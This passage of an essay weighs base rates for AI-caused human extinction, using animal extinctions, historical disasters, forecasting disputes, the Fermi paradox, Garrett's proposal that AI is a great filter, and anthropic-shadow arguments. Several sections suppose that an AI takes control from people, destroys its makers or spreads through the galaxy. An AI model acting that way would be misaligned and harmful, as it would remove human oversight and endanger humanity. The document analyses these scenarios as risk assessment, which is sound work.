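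A reasonable argument for including the apes is that greater intelligence evidently wasn't enough to give them control over other species. Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. However, the question is about AI that surpasses humans, and it seems odd to judge such a system by the average record of 450 primates, most of them monkeys and lemurs. Using only the human figure avoids this problem but leaves a sample of one.

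The estimates also need a timescale, since people took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to calendar time, in which a new species would cause practically no extinctions in its first 50 years, and half to time measured in computation, using Cotra's estimates for brains and AI systems. By the second measure, AI could go through the equivalent of all human history within those 50 years.

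The next table shows the resulting 50-year figures alongside the other classes.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Other threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
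| Serious defects in products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. The geometric mean for existing AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in its class, which is impossible, so there must be an error. Freitas-Groff also calls the fit in that class tenuous. For newly capable species, the means are 8.2 and 0.9 per cent in the body of the document but 6.7 and 0.5 per cent in its summary.

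The figures for inventions come from a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives

chance of extinction from the next one = 1 / (2 + 2n)

The estimate is 5 per cent if one counts nine broad kinds of threatening invention, and 0.6 per cent if one counts 81 separate inventions. The result depends mostly on how finely one divides the list, because the history is the same in both cases and nobody could have recorded an extinction in it.

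Freitas-Groff estimates a starting probability of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. In a separate calculation, Freitas-Groff estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources now available to people. That would not necessarily be bad, because people might still decide what the AI did with those resources.

### Why the choice of average matters

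Most of the gap between 0.03 and 4 per cent comes from the averaging rule. The arithmetic mean adds the n estimates and divides by n, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root. Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds, which are p / (1 − p) for an event with probability p.

With equal weights, the three estimates in the first row of the species table give

arithmetic mean = (50 + 6.25 + 0.11) / 3 = 18.8%

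geometric mean of the odds = (1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) = 0.042, or a probability of 4.0%

Adding one very low estimate widens the gap.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus another 0.11% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 14.1% | 0.3% |

If the fourth estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, because both values add almost nothing to the total, but the geometric mean falls by more than four-fifths. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next lowest value in the class, and the size of that replacement affects the result.

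The right way to combine the estimates depends on what they represent. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's judgements about the same event, but the human and primate figures are more like rival theories about what AI will resemble. If there is an even chance that the risk is 50 per cent and an even chance that it is one in a million, the overall risk is 25 per cent, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds would give 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean therefore seems more appropriate for the species class, though its weights are still guesses. The great ape figure is already an arithmetic mean of one 50 per cent and seven zeros, so averaging it with the human figure uses the same evidence twice.

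Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, defends the opposite preference. He estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1.6 per cent, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several powers of ten, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. That can be true even if the average risk is above 3 per cent. Suppose nine worlds in ten have a risk of 1 per cent and the tenth has a risk of 50 per cent. Most of these worlds are below 3 per cent, but someone who doesn't know which one they live in faces an average risk of 5.9 per cent.

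### Past catastrophes among people

Human history provides another starting point, with many more events. One count, which draws on lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade. That is about 2 per cent a year. Events that killed at least 10 per cent were about a tenth as common, which suggests a simple rule:

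yearly chance of losing at least a share r of humanity = 0.0002 / r

For a loss of 10 per cent this gives 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years.

Extending the rule to human extinction gives a chance of 0.02 per cent a year, or 1 per cent over 50 years. There is little reason to trust that figure. The rule fails even for smaller disasters. It predicts a 20 per cent yearly chance of an event killing at least 0.1 per cent of the population, but the count gave about 8 per cent. Killing the last survivors in scattered places also differs from killing the first tenth of the population. Historians have better records of recent centuries, so the older rates are probably too low.

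All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. None of the many new technologies that appeared over the same centuries caused a loss of this size by itself, which counts somewhat against expecting one from AI. But past disasters often involved either something that could spread by copying itself, such as a disease, or large groups of people acting together, and AI systems can be copied and can coordinate. For these reasons, the researcher who made the count adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent base rate over 25 years. Two-thirds of the resulting 15 per cent estimate therefore comes from an argument about AI rather than from the historical record.

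### Whether any comparison fits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject all such reference classes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers can use past accidents because next year's drivers resemble last year's. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases. We cannot learn from animal extinctions whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

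Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among skilled general forecasters.

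Track records can't settle who is right about such small chances. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities for such events is still useful, including for policy. When forecasters give numbers about AI progress, others can see their mistakes and learn who does consistently well. A government that ignores the risk is also acting on an estimate, even if nobody has written it down.

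It also helps to separate the parts of the question:

risk of extinction = (chance that someone builds superhuman AI) × (chance that people then lose control) × (chance that this leads to extinction)

Animal extinctions are evidence mainly about the last of the three parts. Even if we knew that part exactly, the product would be about as uncertain as the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that these classes cannot give a reliable total, but this does not show that the risk is low.

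Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objects instead that people choose comparisons for the picture they create. For example, Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may attack its owner when it grows up. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee can illustrate a possible danger, but he does not see the comparison as evidence that the danger is likely. He would prefer detailed arguments about AI systems themselves.

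The same problem affects the extinction record. Mammoths died out after they met people, but dogs, wheat and chickens became far more numerous. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* uses the extinctions as a warning, but also finds some hope in dogs and in the survival of Africa's large animals. But Africa did lose some large species, and the survivors had a very long time to adapt to people, whereas AI is developing within decades.

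Barnett expects AI systems to fit into society as helpful products and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A commenter on his post replies that this is still an analogy, because Barnett offers no working model of future AI and is comparing the future to the present. The reply is fair, though current AI systems are at least the same kind of thing as future ones, unlike chimpanzees and retrievers.

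Defenders of historical comparisons, when accused of choosing them selectively, sometimes respond by collecting more. A 2025 collection lists thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI might go wrong and gives several precedents for each. These include Cortés and Pizarro overthrowing large empires with small forces, the East India Company starting as a trading firm and ending up governing much of India, and banks becoming so important that governments could not let them fail.

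A long list of successes is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. If 20 small forces conquered larger societies, the success rate was 80 per cent if 25 tried and 1 per cent if 2,000 tried, but the list would be the same. It would also leave out failures such as the Norse settlers who reached Newfoundland around the year 1000 with iron weapons and soon left. The best defence of the collection is that it is meant only to show that the feared patterns have happened before, and a few clear cases are enough to answer someone who dismisses them as science fiction.

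Others think it is a mistake to exempt AI from comparison. They argue that if people reject every reassuring precedent because superintelligence would be different, no observation can count against the claim that it is dangerous. People can also dismiss any obstacle by assuming enough intelligence to get around it. These critics think this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

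The objection is strongest against people who never say what evidence would change their minds. But sometimes there is a good reason to set a precedent aside. Electricity and television did not automate all intellectual work, but this is weak evidence about AI because neither could do any intellectual work. People who fear AI are also not the only ones who set precedents aside. Narayanan and Kapoor call extinction from AI an event like no other when they reject animal extinctions as a reference class for it. Both sides need to name the difference that makes a precedent irrelevant and explain how it would change the outcome.

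### A cause without a measured strength

An ice-age estimate of climate sensitivity puts numbers on both a cause and a response, and relates them with an equation that also applies to future warming. In the extinction record, researchers can count the response, the share of species lost, reasonably well, and they can date the likely cause, the arrival of people. But nobody has a unit for how much more capable people were than the animals they displaced.

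Without one, the result cannot be scaled up to AI. Ice-age hunters with stone weapons may have eliminated half of all large species, but it does not follow that a wider gap in ability would eliminate more. People today are far more powerful than those hunters, and about 47 per cent of living mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms are threatened with extinction. But Svenning and colleagues also report that Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800 per cent since the 1960s, and its bison population by more than 16,000 per cent, largely because people became more willing to tolerate these animals.

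It is also unclear whether estimates from the extinction record should be raised or lowered to account for the differences between AI and past species. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking the estimates are too low, because AI might far exceed human intelligence, but notes that they could be too high, because people design AI.

The closest thing to an equation comes from data on island birds. Using a 2004 study, Freitas-Groff estimates that each species of predatory mammal that people introduced raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters had no effect. Researchers could count introduced predator species and bird extinctions on many islands and work out how the two were related. But the calculation did not include the intelligence of the predators, which were animals such as rats and cats.

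## The search for earlier technological civilisations in rocks and in the sky

Human evolution and the extinction of large animals are at best partial precedents for advanced AI, because neither involved a machine. A closer precedent would be another technological civilisation, either on Earth long ago or around another star. Nobody has found one, but how strongly this counts as evidence that there were none depends on whether the searches would have detected one.

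### What an industrial civilisation would leave in the rocks

In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and astrophysicist Adam Frank ask whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that existed millions of years before ours. They strongly doubt that there was one. They took the name from a *Doctor Who* story about intelligent reptiles.

Ruins would be hard to find because cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface today, and very little old surface survives. The oldest large area still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Ocean crust sinks back into the Earth's interior, so the sea floor has no sediment older than about 170 million years. Fossils are also rare. Dinosaurs left only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons, and a species that lasted only as long as ours has so far might have left none. Schmidt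 and Frank conclude that geologists would be unlikely to find objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

Chemical traces spread much further. Burning coal and oil has lowered the share of carbon-13 in the air and the sea surface. Fertiliser has changed the nitrogen isotopes in sediments far from any farm, and people now release more lead, chromium and several other metals than natural sources do. In deep-sea mud, which builds up at most a few centimetres per thousand years, these traces will probably form a layer only a few centimetres thick.

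A geologist who found such a layer would have good reason to suspect a natural event. Almost all the changes researchers have found at the PETM, the natural warming 56 million years ago, are similar in direction and size to those expected from human activity. Magma that heats organic-rich rock can release the same kind of carbon as a power station. The speed of the change would not distinguish the two causes either, because sediment blurs fast events.

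Some traces would be more distinctive. Living things make almost all their amino acids in one of two mirror-image forms, whereas most industrial processes produce both. Plutonium-244 has exploding stars as its only known natural source and a half-life of about 81 million years. If a nuclear war had happened at the time of the PETM, about 62 per cent of the plutonium-244 it produced would still exist. But another civilisation might never have made nuclear weapons or plastics, and nobody knows how long plastic lasts in sediment. The traces an industrial civilisation would most likely leave also have natural causes.

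Schmidt and Frank recommend studying how long industrial chemicals survive in mud and re-examining old sediment layers for anomalies. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, also suggests looking for geological structures that large mines might have left. Schmidt and Frank warn that someone could explain almost any puzzling layer by imagining a civilisation that caused it, so the lack of a natural explanation is not evidence of a civilisation.

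Even a confirmed industrial layer would reveal little about AI. If an AI system had destroyed its makers and then broken down, the sediment might look much the same as if a war or an epidemic had killed them. If the system had kept running and expanding, humans might never have evolved. Researchers could therefore find evidence only of technologies that disappeared, and they probably could not tell from the rocks why that happened.

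### Why advanced AI elsewhere might be visible

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The Milky Way has about 300 billion stars, and by most estimates a civilisation would need around 10 million years to settle it, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Machines seem well suited to this because they need no air or food and could survive very long journeys. If advanced AI often arises and usually expands, some of it should have reached our part of the galaxy by now.

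Radio silence is weaker evidence against other civilisations than the lack of settlement. Astronomers could detect ordinary transmissions like ours from only about 60 light years away, a tiny part of the galaxy. Very large engineering projects would be visible from much further away. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight.

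The argument about AI involves a product of three terms:

number of visible AIs = (civilisations that arose) × (share that built advanced AI) × (share of those AIs that expanded visibly)

The silence suggests that the product of the three terms is small, at least in our galaxy, but it doesn't show which term makes it small. Using the silence as evidence about AI requires showing that the first term is large.

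### Whether the silence is surprising

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that nobody knows enough to show that our galaxy should contain other civilisations. Estimates of their number usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of planets with life, and so on. Most people who use it enter a single best guess for each term, as if they were certain of it.

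Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented example. The chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10^43. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

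Their own estimates of the real uncertainties give an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53 and 99.6 per cent after accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. The low figure is based only on failed radio searches, and the high one assumes that any long-lived civilisation would have settled our region.

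The result depends heavily on how rare the origin of life could be, and Sandberg and colleagues allow a range with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Someone could reasonably object that so wide a range makes an empty galaxy likely almost by assumption. They therefore also ran the calculation by mixing values from other researchers' published estimates, and found a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. This is lower, but still high enough that the silence should not be surprising.

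The silence has the largest effect on the most uncertain terms. In these calculations, it lowers the median share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of at most about 2. The silence is therefore very weak evidence that civilisations like ours soon die out. It would be stronger evidence if scientists learned that life and intelligence arise easily. Signs of life on many other planets, for instance, would make the silence more worrying for us.

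### Garrett's proposal that AI ends civilisations early

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI explains why we have not detected other civilisations. A Great Filter is a barrier that almost no life gets past on its way to an advanced civilisation, an idea that *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) traces to Robin Hanson. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, argues that AI advances much faster than space travel. Civilisations would then face superintelligent AI while they still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could destroy them. He estimates that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to use radio.

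He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the other terms, it becomes

number of civilisations now = 0.01 × (average lifetime in years)

This gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy, few enough for radio searches to miss. But the lifetime comes from Garrett's argument about AI, not from any observation. With the less optimistic values that biologists tend to prefer, the galaxy would be nearly empty even if civilisations lasted far longer. The lack of detected signals is therefore consistent with Garrett's proposal but is only weak evidence for it.

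His optimistic values also require the filter to be almost perfectly reliable. A value of 0.01 means one new civilisation every century, or 100 million in 10 billion years. If one in a million survived and spread, a hundred could have reached us. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to such explanations, noting that the paradox would remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves.

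An AI that destroyed its makers might survive them. Garrett says that a superintelligent AI would probably not need biological life and could quickly eliminate it. He also says that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. If that happened often, we should see the machines even though their makers were gone. His argument therefore explains the lack of signals from other civilisations only if the machines perish too. That outcome fits a nuclear war started by automated weapons better than a deliberate takeover by a superintelligence.

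The silence is therefore evidence against the combined claim that civilisations are common, that AI usually replaces them, and that the AI then expands in ways we could see. AI that stays near home or fails along with its makers would be consistent with the silence. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes it as hard to explain why a civilisation with self-running AI industry would send nothing outward, but suggests that it might send only quiet probes or archives. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) proposes that rapid technological change shortens the period in which anyone could detect a civilisation.

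If civilisations are very rare, we can learn almost nothing about AI from not having detected any others. We might be the first in our galaxy to build it, and the sky would look empty whether AI usually replaces its makers or never does.

### The anthropic shadow

The sky may also look empty because of an observation selection effect. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom list a "hostile space-colonizing robot race" among possible catastrophes. If such machines destroyed every young civilisation they reached, only civilisations they had not reached would be left to see an empty sky.

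Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this reasoning to the Earth's own past. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such Earths, 50 have no eruption, and people survive on 5 of the 50 that do have one. Of the 55 Earths with survivors, 5 have therefore had an eruption, or about 9 per cent. The true risk is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their planets' histories.

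The gap widens as disasters become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about an event that nobody could survive. Evidence from elsewhere is less affected, so astronomers can count asteroids directly instead of relying only on craters.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this conclusion is wrong because it leaves out half the evidence. Survivors do see too few eruptions for a given level of risk, but their survival is itself a reason to think the risk is low, and the two effects cancel. In the table, people do not know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 10 or 50 per cent, and they again have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption.

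| Observation in one period | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 50% | Support for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive | 91% | 55% | 1.65 to 1 |
| No eruption, given that they survived | 98.9% | 90.9% | 1.09 to 1 |
| Both | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 |

The last row is the same as for a coin that has either a 10 or a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and has just landed tails. After ten quiet periods, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 357 to 1. Someone who ignored the first row would calculate only 2.3 to 1.

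Thomas seems to be right about this model, in which somebody is alive in every generation. In a dangerous world most people would live early, so living late is evidence of safety. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that even the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle behind the sceptical reading of human evolution, does not support the shadow. The shadow is harder to dismiss when nobody can exist until a very long process, such as the evolution of intelligence, is complete, though Thomas extends his criticism to such models too.

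### Natural extinction and new technology

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's long survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

chance of survival = e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, we would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly no higher than that. If we count the 2 million years since the first members of our genus, the yearly risk that gives a 10 per cent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

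The team also tested whether a selection effect could undermine these limits. In one model, the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate. Even if it usually takes billions of years to arise, the limits change by less than a factor of two. When extinction is likely, the few species that develop this ability in time must do so early, so they see a shorter past than we do.

The limits fail if becoming a scientific species takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, because every such species would then find that it had survived that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing does not look fixed. Typical extinction rates for other mammals are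 also consistent with the limits.

None of this applies to risks that our ancestors did not face. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the lower of those odds would mean a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on the natural rate.

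The main reason survival so far does not prove that advanced AI is safe is that the record is so short. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction each year, people would still have a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years. Five safe years would therefore be only weak evidence against a risk that high, and even weaker evidence against a risk that began with more capable systems.
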